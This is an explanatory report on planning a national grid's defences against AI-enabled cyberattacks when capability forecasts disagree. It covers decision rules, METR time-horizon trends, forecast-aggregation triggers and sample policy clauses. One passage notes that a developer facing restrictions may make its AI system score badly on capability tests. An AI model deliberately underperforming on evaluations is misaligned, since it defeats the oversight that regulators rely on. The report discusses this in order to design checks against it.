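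Rules about which risks officials may consider can make waiting the default without anyone choosing it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the British government's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. If the ministry followed that practice, a threat would enter its assessment at most 24 months before it arrived. An 18-month project would then leave at most six months to debate, approve and fund the order.

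OpenAI treated caution as the default in 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased AI system, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, without first establishing that Astra had reached that level. On 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company designated Astra its first AI system at the critical level, and two days later it began a limited release.

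OpenAI's decision concerned an existing AI system that the company could test, so it is not an example of a policy tied to forecasts. The uncertainty lasted 25 days, whereas the ministry could wait two years to learn whether its forecasts were right. Forecasts also meet the condition "cannot rule it out" much more easily than test results do, because hardly any capability model gives an ability a zero chance of appearing within two years. A ministry that acted on everything its models couldn't rule out would have to buy protection against nearly every ability anyone had thought of. OpenAI also bore much of the burden of its own caution, which is rarely true of a regulator.

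The ministry could reasonably choose different defaults for different measures. The watch is cheap, quick to set up and easy to disband, so setting it up is a sensible default. The cut-off could cause a blackout, so it should stay off the grid until engineers agree it is reliable. The new network is the hardest case, because it takes too long to build to wait for proof and costs too much to order on one model's forecast.

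### Looking for an option that every model supports

A better set of options can make the default less important. Suppose the ministry could test AI systems on a simplified copy of its network before deciding on the 10 million watch. The test takes six months and gives a warning in 80% of cases where the ability will arrive, and in 10% of cases where it won't. After a warning, setting up the watch in a hurry costs 12 million. If there is no warning, the ministry does without it and loses 100 million if the ability arrives anyway. Ignoring the price of the test and the risk of an attack during those six months, the expected cost in millions is

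12 × (0.8*p* + 0.1 × (1 − *p*)) + 100 × 0.2*p* = 1.2 + 28.4*p*.

| Option | At a 5% forecast | At a 40% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Never set up the watch | 5 million | 40 million |
| Set it up now | 10 million | 10 million |
| Test first | 2.6 million | 12.6 million |

Setting up the watch now is better than doing nothing under only some of the models' forecasts, but testing first is better than doing nothing under every forecast from 5% to 40%. The ministry would therefore run the test even under Bewley's rule, and it could pay up to 2.4 million for the test before doing nothing became the better choice under any model. Testing first also has the smallest maximum regret, at 2.6 million. Under maxmin, however, the ministry would set up the watch immediately.

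The agreement depends on the error rates that all the forecasts in the example assume for the test. The test is less useful if AI systems that pass on a simplified copy of the network often fail against the real one, or if systems that fail on the copy often succeed against the real one. Waiting for the test also makes no sense if the ability could arrive before the monitoring is ready.

### Robust decision making

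Robust decision making is a systematic way to search for options like this. It grew out of work at RAND, where researchers in the early 1980s were arguing over the value of detailed combat simulations. When a British fleet set off for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the simulations' supporters to predict the war before the fleet arrived. The supporters declined, saying the simulations were for insight, not prediction. Robust decision making gives such imperfect simulations a clearer purpose, which is to help analysts find out when a plan would fail.

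Participants first agree on what they want to achieve, which actions they could take, what they are uncertain about and how these are connected. Analysts then run each plan through many possible futures, without deciding how likely those futures are, and search the results for the conditions under which plans succeed or fail. The participants use these findings to improve the plans and add new ones, then repeat the process. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners already work similarly, preparing for serious contingencies without first agreeing on how probable each one is.

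Suppose the grid loses an average of 50 million for every month that the ability exists and the new network does not. The ministry can order the network now, order it when the ability appears, or build it in stages. Under the staged plan, the ministry would spend 40 million now on site work and parts, which would take nine months. It would finish the network when an AI system first broke into a simplified copy, which would take nine more months and cost another 170 million. The table gives the total cost in millions for different arrival dates.

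| Plan | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Never | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order now | 500 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Order when the ability appears | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 0 | 900 |
| Staged, with six months' warning | 510 | 360 | 360 | 40 | 160 |
| Staged, with no warning | 660 | 660 | 660 | 40 | 460 |

With six months' warning, the staged plan is never far behind the best choice, whichever date turns out to be right. Without a warning, it does much worse than ordering now. It becomes the better of the two at 5.2 months of warning. A full study would vary the monthly loss, the building time and the network's quality over thousands of runs, but its most useful result would probably be a condition like this. The ministry's experts could then stop arguing about the arrival date and concentrate on whether a break-in on the simplified copy would come at least 5.2 months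 before one on the real network. They may disagree about that forecast too, but it is narrower and they can study it with tests.

### Adaptive pathways

The staged plan leaves one decision for later, and adaptive pathways extend the idea to a series of decisions. Planners list the possible actions and work out the conditions under which each would stop being good enough. They then map which actions could follow each one, and favour first steps that keep good options open. Mengesha and colleagues include Dutch flood protection among the fields that plan by monitoring events and adapting to them.

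The grid's pathway might start with the manual fallback at its substations. That could be enough while attacks are rare and affect a few substations at a time, but not once AI systems could disable more substations than the ministry has crews for. The ministry would need the new network by then, so it has to decide early enough to finish building it. If building takes 18 months, the ministry needs a warning sign that appears 18 months ahead. If it has already done the site work, it needs only nine months' warning.

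The disagreement between forecasts now affects mainly when the ministry takes each step, and much less which plan it starts with. The manual fallback and the site work could both be justified whether a model forecasts the ability in one year or in five. But the approach works only if progress is gradual enough for signs to appear in time, and if the ministry acts when they do. A ministry that plans to decide later can easily keep postponing the decision. Keeping options open also costs money, including 40 million for site work that the ministry may never use.

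### Measures that are cheap under every model

Some measures are worth taking whichever forecast is used, because their break-even probability under the cost-loss rule is below the lowest forecast in the ensemble. Benefits that don't depend on the ability lower a measure's break-even probability. If the ministry's watch would also save 6 million by catching human intruders, its net cost would fall from 10 million to 4 million. Its break-even probability would then be 4%, below even the 5% forecast, so all the forecasts would justify the watch, not just some of them. Officials who favour a measure have a reason to exaggerate such side benefits, so these estimates need the same checks as the forecasts.

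In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, set out a programme on this principle for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They are concerned that AI systems may automate AI research, and they are unsure whether deliberately slowing it would do more good than harm. They therefore look for preparations that impose low costs, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely. Their other criteria are that a measure should

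- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI abilities as little as possible
- avoid putting more cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulatory system that others are likely to misuse.

One recommendation is for AI companies to publish more about how far they have automated their research. Fist and colleagues would leave the disclosure of scientific information voluntary, but want Congress to legislate on safety incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency about how companies manage risk. These measures would give capability forecasters better data and help the government respond, so they have some value even to people who expect slow progress.

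People can disagree about which measures are low-regret. One of the programme's seven areas is extending the American lead over China, to buy time for managing risks and gain influence in negotiations. Sarma and colleagues mention that some analysts see the competition itself as one of the greatest sources of danger. On that view, a measure that intensifies the race could be a serious mistake. Such a measure is low-regret only under models in which a longer lead makes countries safer.

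Cheap and broadly useful measures may also be too weak for the worst cases. Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 abilities a government might need in an AI crisis. In a pilot, they rated 13 of them against scenarios involving cyberattacks, biological threats, loss of control over AI and concentration of power. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules, so a government could start on both before settling its attitude to risk.

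The order changed when Mengesha and colleagues counted only actions that would alter the course of the crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, and containing the deployment of an AI system met it in 32%, the highest share. The ratings came from their own team, with at most two per item, and they treat the exact ranking as tentative. The result still illustrates a danger for the ministry, which could adopt every low-regret measure on its list, such as reporting duties and better coordination, and be left with a control network that an AI system could take over. Sarma and colleagues add that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines.

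### What the scenarios and options leave out

Planning without probabilities moves much of the problem of shared errors into the choice of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues report that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency concerned terrorism. If planners rank measures by the share of these scenarios in which each one helps, a measure useful only against terrorism scores up to 80%, while one useful only in the other three scores 20%. The selection of scenarios then has much the same effect as giving terrorism a weight of 80%, even though nobody assigned it a probability.

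A list can also include the right danger but describe it in the wrong form. Pandemic influenza was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as they did with COVID-19. Similarly, the ministry might plan only for AI systems that attack through the internet, when the actual attack arrives in equipment from a supplier.

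Mengesha and colleagues try to reduce this bias by declaring their dimensions in advance. For cyberattacks, they ask whether someone intends the harm, whether access to the AI system is concentrated or widespread, and whether a human approves the decisive action. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight combinations, and they look for a scenario for each. This prevents planners from filling the list with variations on a favourite story, but it doesn't reveal dimensions they failed to consider. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that another team would choose different dimensions, and that their own scenarios fit rapid AI progress better than slow progress.

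The list of options has the same limitation. Helgeson points out that decision rules such as maxmin start from an existing table of actions and possible states of the world. Analysts who use methods for deep uncertainty put more work into drawing up that table, and they can improve it through repeated rounds of analysis. But simplifying the states loses detail. When planners divide the future into "the ability arrives" and "it doesn't", the first category covers both an AI system that can switch off one substation and one that can hold the whole grid for a week.

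All the plans for the new network make an assumption of this kind, that the network would keep AI systems out. If it wouldn't, ordering now, ordering later and building in stages would all waste the money, and testing the plans against a thousand arrival dates would not reveal the problem. The manual fallback depends less on this assumption, because crews can run the substations by hand however the intruder got in. But it would help little if the attack had physically damaged the substations.

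## A full example on the length of tasks AI can complete

So far the forecasts in the ministry's ensemble have been invented, because nobody has published a probability of an AI system taking over a defended control network within 24 months. Forecasters have published views on a simpler question, whether an AI system will complete 8-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2028. The ministry can run its whole procedure on that question. The measure at issue is still the 18-month order for a new control network. Where no source gives a probability, the example uses one labeled as assumed.

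### Wording the question

METR's time horizon is the natural yardstick, taken at 80% success instead of the 50% that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed. The question then becomes: *Will METR publish an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours for any AI system by 31 December 2028?*

The horizon averages over tasks that an AI system completes with different reliability, so a yes would not mean that the system succeeds at every 8-hour task four times out of five. Cotra counts 19 software tasks in METR's data that would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

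The deadline leaves enough time to build the network. A network ordered at the end of November 2026 would be ready in May 2028, and one ordered at the next six-monthly review would be ready in November 2028, a month before the deadline.

### Dates from the trend

On 8 May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. Eight hours is 2.58 times as long, or log₂(2.58) = 1.37 doublings. Multiplying 1.37 by each published doubling time and counting from 8 May gives these dates.

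| Trend | Doubling time | 80% horizon reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR, from 2024 | 89 days | 6 September 2026 |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 5 October 2026 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, converted to hours | 4 months | 21 October 2026 |
| METR, from 2023 | 131 days | 3 November 2026 |
| METR, from 2019 | 196 days | 1 February 2027 |

The second row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The third is the earlier conversion from index points, based on Naam's rule of thumb. Naam also puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours. Starting from 4 hours would leave one doubling and make every date five to ten weeks earlier.

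All the METR doubling times are for the 50% horizon, so the table assumes that the 80% horizon grows equally fast. METR describes the two trends as very similar. Recent figures allow a rough check. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum notes, gives GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025. Growth from 25 minutes to 3 hours 6 minutes in nine months is a doubling every 95 days. Some of that growth may come from METR's change of task suite in January, which raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If its 80% horizon rose by the same proportion, the doubling time is about four months, well within the range in the table.

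Commenters on the forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* noticed that the 50% horizons had started growing faster than the 80% horizons, after years of growing at the same rate. One suggested that measurement noise had inflated the 50% figures.

The choice of doubling time hardly matters for this deadline. There are 968 days between 8 May 2026 and the end of 2028, so the 80% horizon would fall short of eight hours only if it took more than 23 months to double, which is 3.6 times as long as the slowest estimate in the table. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR put the speed-up at Anthropic at 1.9 times the earlier pace. If horizons sped up by the same factor, the projected dates, which already meet the deadline, would move earlier.

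### The panel's dates

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI system would achieve 80% success, by METR's measure, on software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more. The median superforecaster gave even odds of this happening by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037.

The wording differs slightly from the ministry's. "Eight hours or more" could include tasks that take weeks, and a forecaster who read it that way would give a later date. The panel also started from an older figure. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, or 2.4 doublings short of eight. The Mythos Preview result cut that gap by more than one doubling, but METR published it only three days before the survey closed, so many members had probably answered without it.

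The experts' short-term forecasts also fit poorly with their long-term ones. They expected an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027. For it to reach eight hours only in 2030, the doubling time after 2026 would have to lengthen to between 29 and 39 months. The two medians may come from different experts, and some experts may expect investment to collapse or METR to stop measuring. Still, the panel's late dates are hard to explain unless the experts expected a sharp slowdown or read the question more strictly.

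The ministry needs probabilities for the end of 2028, and the published medians don't give them for the experts or the public. This example assumes that each group assigns the same chance of arrival to each year until the ability appears, and that each median falls at the end of the year named. The probabilities by the end of 2028 are then 50% for the superforecasters, 33% for the experts and 15% for the public.

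Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* answers a related question. It expects AI systems to have a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on fairly difficult software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. METR's tasks are also mostly easy to check, so this forecast implies a yes to the ministry's question, even though it uses the lower success rate. The post also gives slightly less than a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. It therefore expects AI systems to manage extremely long tasks of one kind without being able to replace the people who do the surrounding work.

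### Counting the votes

This example assumes that each of the five trends implies a 90% probability by the end of 2028, with the other 10% covering a long stall. Together with the three panel groups, that makes eight forecasts.

The break-even point depends on how likely it is that AI with an 8-hour horizon could take over the grid's control network. If it always could, the preventable loss would be 1 billion and the break-even point 20%, as before. If it could only half the time, which is also an assumption, the average preventable loss would be 500 million and the break-even point 40%. The lower loss already accounts for doubt about whether success on tests carries over to the grid, so the ministry must not also lower the forecasts for that reason.

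In a plain count, seven of the eight forecasts are above 20% and six are above 40%. With an agreement threshold of 60%, the ministry would order the network at either break-even point.

But five of those votes depend on one dataset, METR's. Three of the trends use METR's horizons with different starting years, and the fourth comes from METR's latest update. The fifth converts index points into hours using the AI systems in METR's sample. Other apparent confirmations also depend on METR's analysis. Epoch AI takes the time horizons on its website directly from it, and the simulation by Lifland and colleagues started from the same horizons. The five dates span five months mainly because the calculations weight recent years differently. Their closeness is not evidence that METR measured the right thing.

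For instance, Witkin complains that METR based its human times on a very small and biased sample of people. If an expert needs only half the listed time, an eight-hour task appears in the data as a 16-hour task. Every trend then needs one more doubling, so all five dates move later, the last of them to August 2027.

The ministry therefore counts the trends as one vote. It counts the three panel groups separately, although they were all forecasting METR's measure too. It then allows for errors shared by the trends and all three panel groups. It assumes a 20% chance that all four are wrong in the same way, and a 20% probability that AI will have the ability in that case. Each forecast *p* becomes 0.8 × *p* + 0.2 × 20%.

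| Group | Forecast | After the reserve | Above 20%? | Above 40%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-based trends | 90% (assumed) | 76% | Yes | Yes |
| Superforecasters | 50% | 44% | Yes | Yes |
| Experts | 33% (assumed) | 30% | Yes | No |
| Public | 15% (assumed) | 16% | No | No |

Three of the four groups now support the order at a break-even point of 20%, which meets the threshold. At 40%, only two do, so the order fails. Grouping reversed the second result, although the forecasts did not change.

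### The nested ranges

The confidence approach starts from the same four adjusted forecasts. The middle two give a range of 30% to 44%, and all four give 16% to 76%. A third range, 5% to 95%, is an assumption that leaves room for models nobody has built. The table shows what the ministry would do under maxmin and under the unanimity rule, with no order as the default.

| Range | Unanimity, break-even 20% | Maxmin, break-even 20% | Unanimity, break-even 40% | Maxmin, break-even 40% |
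|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–44% | Order | Order | No order | Order |
| 16–76% | No order | Order | No order | Order |
| 5–95% | No order | Order | No order | Order |

The ministry decided earlier that the network requires Medium confidence. It is doubtful that the 16% to 76% range qualifies, because the suggested standard was 40 settled forecasts and two unrelated sources of data, and here every group forecasts one organisation's measurements. A strict ministry would rate that range Low and use the widest range for the network. The outcome would be the same, because both ranges contain both break-even points, so the decision depends entirely on whether the ministry has adopted unanimity or maxmin.

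### Which choices change the decision

Returning to the vote, the next table changes one choice at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Break-even 20% | Break-even 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 4, order | 2 of 4, no order |
| Count all eight forecasts separately | 7 of 8, order | 6 of 8, order |
| Treat the whole panel as one group | 2 of 2, order | 1 of 2, no order |
| Leave out the public | 3 of 3, order | 2 of 3, order |
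| Add Redwood Research as a group, at an assumed 95% | 4 of 5, order | 3 of 5, order |
| Drop the reserve | 3 of 4, order | 2 of 4, no order |
| Assume no chance of the ability if all groups are wrong | 3 of 4, order | 1 of 4, no order |
| Lower the agreement threshold to 50% | 3 of 4, order | 2 of 4, order |
| Raise the agreement threshold to 80% | 3 of 4, no order | 2 of 4, no order |
| Assume 16% for the experts, not 33% | 2 of 4, no order | 2 of 4, no order |

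At 20%, the order survives most of these changes. Its weak point is the experts' 33%, which depends on an assumption about the shape of their forecast. If their dates instead followed a bell curve centred on the end of 2030, with a standard deviation of two years, the probability by the end of 2028 would be 16%, and the order would fail. The Forecasting Research Institute could remove this uncertainty by asking its panel for the probability directly.

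Asking again would also help at 40%. The experts' vote there changes to yes if their forecast rises above 45%, which is quite possible now that they can take the Mythos Preview result into account. The ministry could also reasonably leave out the public, because they have no special knowledge of AI, but it has to decide that before seeing the forecasts.

The break-even point matters more than any of these choices. It equals 20% divided by the chance, which nobody has measured, that an AI with an 8-hour horizon can take over the network. The order needs three votes and the third-highest forecast is 30%, so it goes through only if that chance is above about 66%.

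Evidence from real work suggests caution. Naam's adjusted figure for the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks is 16 minutes, 4.9 doublings short of eight hours. Counting from the end of October 2026, the horizon would reach eight hours in June 2028 if it doubled every four months, and in September 2029 if it doubled every seven. The answer would therefore depend on the doubling time, which made no difference on METR's tasks.

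OpenAI's raw figures look more favourable to a yes. The success rate of its AI agents on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. If the odds of success kept growing at that pace, the rate would reach 80% around September 2027. If the rate itself rose in a straight line, it would get there around the end of that year. Seven months is a short record for either projection, and most of those tasks take less than eight hours. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also reports that none of the six AI systems Epoch AI tried on its own work tasks met its standard for employees.

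None of this work involved breaking into a network, so the ministry would learn more from trials on a replica of its own network than from another trend line.

### The ceiling of METR's tasks

By the end of November 2026, four of the five projected dates had passed. Judging whether the ability has arrived depends on what METR can measure, and METR was running out of tasks that were long enough. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current suite.

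That limit applies to the 50% horizon, but it also affects a trigger set at eight hours on the 80% horizon, because METR reads both figures off the same fitted curve. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was about 16 hours, roughly five times its 80% horizon. With the same ratio, an AI system with an 80% horizon of eight hours would have a 50% horizon of about 41 hours. With Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of nearly eleven, it would be 86 hours. On the suite METR was using in May, the highest 80% horizon within the reliable range was therefore about three hours, and Mythos Preview had already reached it.

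A trigger at eight hours could then be met too late or too early. METR might decline to publish a figure it doesn't trust, leaving the trigger unmet after the ability exists. Or it might publish a figure based on only a few tasks. If an AI system solved four of the five long tasks on which METR had timed people, the 95% interval for its true success rate would run from 28% to 99%. Even with 24 successes on 30 such tasks, the interval would run from 61% to 92%.

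The update by Kinniment and colleagues on 20 November raised the ceiling by adding tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as Newsroom America reported. New tasks can also change the measured horizons of existing AI systems. When METR enlarged its suite in January, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither system had changed. Revisions of that size would turn Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes into 4 hours 48 minutes or 1 hour 20 minutes. The upward revision would remove nearly half of the 1.37 doublings that the trends still had to cover.

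Faisal writes, citing The Information, that recent AI systems such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week (40 hours). He gives no success rate. If 40 hours were the 80% horizon, AI would already have passed the question's threshold. It is more probably the 50% horizon, which METR usually puts first. Dividing 40 hours by Mythos Preview's ratio of 50% to 80% horizon gives an 80% horizon of 7.8 hours, just below the threshold. Using Claude Opus 4.5's ratio gives 3.7 hours, less than half the threshold. Naam's comparison, which infers horizons from the capability index, implies about 8.8 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 for Google.

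These figures are conversions, but the question is about an 80% horizon published by METR, so the ministry should look up the 80% figures from the longer suite before it counts any votes. A figure of eight hours or more would answer the question and make the forecasts irrelevant. In that case, even with a network ordered that day, the grid would lack the new protection for 18 months after the ability appeared, and the ministry would need the security watch and the manual fallback in the meantime. If the figure is only slightly below eight hours, the forecasts should all move up, and the remaining uncertainty will be about whether such an AI system can break into a defended network.

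## Writing the rule into a policy and maintaining it

A policy's trigger, the stated condition that puts a step into effect, can be based on a forecast or a measurement. Because a published measurement can overtake the forecasts, the policy has to state in advance which steps a forecast can trigger and which require a measurement.

### Triggers based on forecasts and on measurements

A forecast trigger provides lead time. If enough capability models forecast the ability within 24 months, the ministry can finish a network that takes 18 months to build before the ability arrives. However, the ministry has to act before anyone can check the forecasts, and even afterwards a single outcome is weak evidence of their accuracy. If a model gives the ability a 30% chance of appearing and it doesn't appear, the model may still have been right.

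A measured trigger depends on a test result, such as an AI system breaking into a simplified copy of the network in two of ten attempts. A developer who disputes the result can ask for a repeat. But an 18-month project then starts only when the danger is close or already present.

The ministry could recover the lead time by setting the measured trigger well below the dangerous level, but the size of that margin is itself a forecast. If the length of tasks AI systems can do doubles every *d* months and the measure takes *b* months, the trigger has to be lower by a factor of

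2^(*b*/*d*).

For an 18-month project, the factor is about 23 if the doubling time is four months and about 6 if it is seven. If the ability corresponds to 40-hour tasks, the trigger should be set at 1.8 hours for the four-month doubling time and 6.7 hours for the seven-month one. An official who chooses the margin is therefore assuming a doubling time without consulting any other model.

Measured triggers are also hard to verify. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' published thresholds differ substantially, and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm whether an AI system has crossed one. A developer facing restrictions also has a reason to make its system score badly. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) describes an assessment method intended to prevent this.

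The two kinds of trigger work better together, with forecasts starting preparation and measurements starting restrictions. Agreement among forecasts is a defensible reason to order a network, because that restricts nobody, but a developer that has to withhold an AI system can reasonably ask for evidence about that system. Preparation can include drafting the restriction and deciding who has the authority to impose it, so that it can take effect within days of a test.

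Each month of warning then shortens the restriction by a month. If the models agree 12 months before an AI system passes the test, the ministry needs to restrict access for only the last six months of building. If they never agree, it needs to restrict access for all 18 months. The design fails if a developer publishes an AI system for anyone to download before testing it, because the copies can't be recalled. Testing therefore has to come before release, and Sarma and colleagues point out that this requires staff who can assess AI systems and trusted access to developers' unreleased ones.

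### Existing triggers and the nearest proposals

As of November 2026, no government, regulator or AI developer appears to have adopted a policy that depends on agreement among capability forecasting models. The triggers in use are based on tests or estimates of harm. California's SB 53, for instance, requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

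Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for reassessment, which are AI systems completing software projects of several weeks and AI systems substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Both are measurements, and either would require planners to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines, but not to adopt a particular policy. The first may be close, since Faisal reports that AI systems can finish tasks of about a working week. Whether the second has been met depends on what the ministry counts. If AI systems write 80% of a laboratory's code, run 60% of its experiments and choose 10% of its research questions, they pass the 50% threshold for code and experiments but not for research questions.

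*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes a more formal proposal, in which thresholds are expressed as probabilities so that regulators can tell when they are getting close to one. The probabilities would come from a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each item depends on the items that point to it. Crossing the threshold could lead to a mandatory audit or a pause in deployment.

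A small invented network shows how this works. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the ability exists and a 60% chance that the grid's defences are good. The chance of a successful attack within a year depends on both:

| | Good defences | Weak defences |
|---|---|---|
| Ability exists | 5% | 20% |
| Ability doesn't exist | 0.5% | 2% |

Weighting the four cases gives a 4.1% chance of a successful attack. An AI system then tests positive on a test that returns a positive result 80% of the time when the ability exists and 10% of the time when it doesn't. This raises the chance that the ability exists to 77% and the chance of a successful attack to 8.8%. With a threshold of 5%, that triggers the measure. But if inspectors had confirmed that the defences were good, the chance of a successful attack after the same test result would be only 4.0%, and the measure would not be triggered.

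The method therefore ties the trigger to risk instead of capability, and an ensemble of capability models could supply the first probability. The method's drawback is that it needs many judgments. A yes-or-no item with three yes-or-no causes requires eight probabilities, and one with ten requires 1,024. Standard Bayesian networks also can't represent feedback loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other. The paper works through a case study on phishing and doesn't propose a definitive threshold.

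The European Union comes closest to using forecasts in official practice. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced AI systems can meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. In a statement published with the *AI Act Documents*, the chairs who led the drafting call the Code a voluntary tool. Developers who sign it agree to estimate when they will have a system above the highest risk tier that any of their systems has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, must explain their assumptions, and may draw on forecasts made with other developers. They also agree to model the risks with state-of-the-art methods, though Jackson and colleagues observe that the Code does not define "state of the art".

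These estimates don't put any measure into effect. The Commission's taskforce of signatories has discussed combining them into a view of the whole industry, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Combining them would need care, because each company forecasts its own AI systems, while a ministry wants to know when any company will reach the ability. Suppose four companies each forecast a 20% chance of reaching it within a year. The probability that at least one does so is 59% if their outcomes are independent, but 20% if they all succeed or fail together. An average or a count of the four forecasts would be the same in both cases.

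Developers' own thresholds concern AI systems that already exist. In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds in their safety frameworks, including these:

| Developer | What the AI system must be able to do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
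| Google | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at a severe scale |
| Microsoft, Critical | Help a low-skilled person exploit major flaws, or an expert with ample resources attack hardened targets in new ways |
| Amazon, Critical | Enable a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks that use them |
| Meta | Break into a well-protected company network from start to finish, among other outcomes |
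| xAI | No cyber threshold, only a policy of refusing harmful requests |

An AI system that helped only experts attack a power grid would probably meet Microsoft's wording but not Amazon's. Developers can also change their thresholds, or the consequences of crossing them, at any time. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, a month after the comparison. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules as well. A government that borrowed a developer's threshold would need to copy the wording into its own rule so that the developer couldn't change when the rule applies.

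### The clauses, with a sample text

A rule based on agreement among models needs more clauses than a simple test threshold, because the set of models can change. The following text would suit the ministry, which could put longer details in schedules. The numbers are illustrative.

1. *Question.* Every forecast answers the question in Schedule 1, about the control network as it stood on 1 January 2027.
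2. *Register.* The registrar publishes each capability model's forecast, method, data, main assumptions, authors and funders.
3. *Admission and retirement.* Anyone may submit a model. The registrar judges the method without seeing the forecast. A new model first votes at the second regular count after its admission. The registrar retires a model if its authors miss two regular counts in a row or leave a proven error uncorrected for six months.
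4. *Groups.* The registrar groups the models by their main source of data. Each group has one vote, based on its median forecast after the reserve in Schedule 2.
5. *Start.* The ministry orders the network when at least 60% of the groups put the probability above 20%.
6. *Default.* Until then, the ministry maintains the security watch and the manual fallback, and does not order the network.
7. *Counts.* The registrar reruns the count every 1 March and 1 September, and within 30 days of any event in Schedule 3.
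8. *Stop.* The ministry cancels the order only if, at two regular counts in a row, fewer than 60% of the groups put the probability above the break-even point for finishing the work.
9. *Restrictions.* The regulator may restrict access to an AI system only after that system breaks into the simplified copy in at least two of ten attempts. The restriction ends when the new network is running.
10. *Override.* The minister may start or suspend the order against the count for up to 90 days, and must publish the reasons. Only parliament may extend this.
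11. *Expiry.* The rule lapses after three years unless parliament renews it. Orders already placed continue. If an AI system passes the test in Schedule 1 first, the ministry orders the network without a count.

The stop clause prevents the order from switching on and off. Suppose five groups vote, so the order needs three of them, and the third-highest forecast at successive counts is 21%, 18%, 22% and 17%. With a single level of 20%, the ministry would order, cancel, reorder and cancel again. Once work has started, the ministry should consider only the remaining cost, because it can't recover what it has already spent. If it has spent 80 million of the 200 million, finishing costs 120 million and would still prevent a loss of 1 billion, so the break-even point falls from 20% to 12%. All four forecasts are above 12%, so the work would continue. This gives officials who favour the network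 a reason to spend quickly, so the auditor should look for payments that run ahead of construction.

Schedule 3 would list the events that require an extra count. Experts at the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues generally agreed that risk models should be updated when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. Suitable events include the release of a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, an important test result and the failure of a central assumption. The fixed dates are still useful because, without them, somebody could avoid a count by denying that anything important had happened.

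Sarma and colleagues object that nobody can foresee the right response to a trigger, and an override partly answers this. A developer might privately tell the regulator about an unreleased AI system that no capability model includes. The minister should be able to act on this information at once, and to suspend an order after discovering a fault in the network's design. The time limit matters because a minister with a permanent override could ignore every count.

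### How the rule can fail

Giving each group one vote makes it harder to win by adding near-copies, but doesn't prevent it. If a group's forecasts are 12%, 16% and 24%, its median is 16% and it votes no. Adding two near-copies at 25% would raise the median to 24% and change its vote to yes. Someone could also try to get near-copies accepted as new groups. If two of five groups vote yes, three more yes votes would make it five of eight, or 63%, which starts the order. The registrar should be suspicious of several submissions shortly before a deadline, shared code or funding, and forecasts that always move together. It can test for the problem by repeating the count, leaving out models admitted in the past year. The waiting period in clause 3 gives it time to do this, but it also keeps good new models out of the vote for six months to a year.

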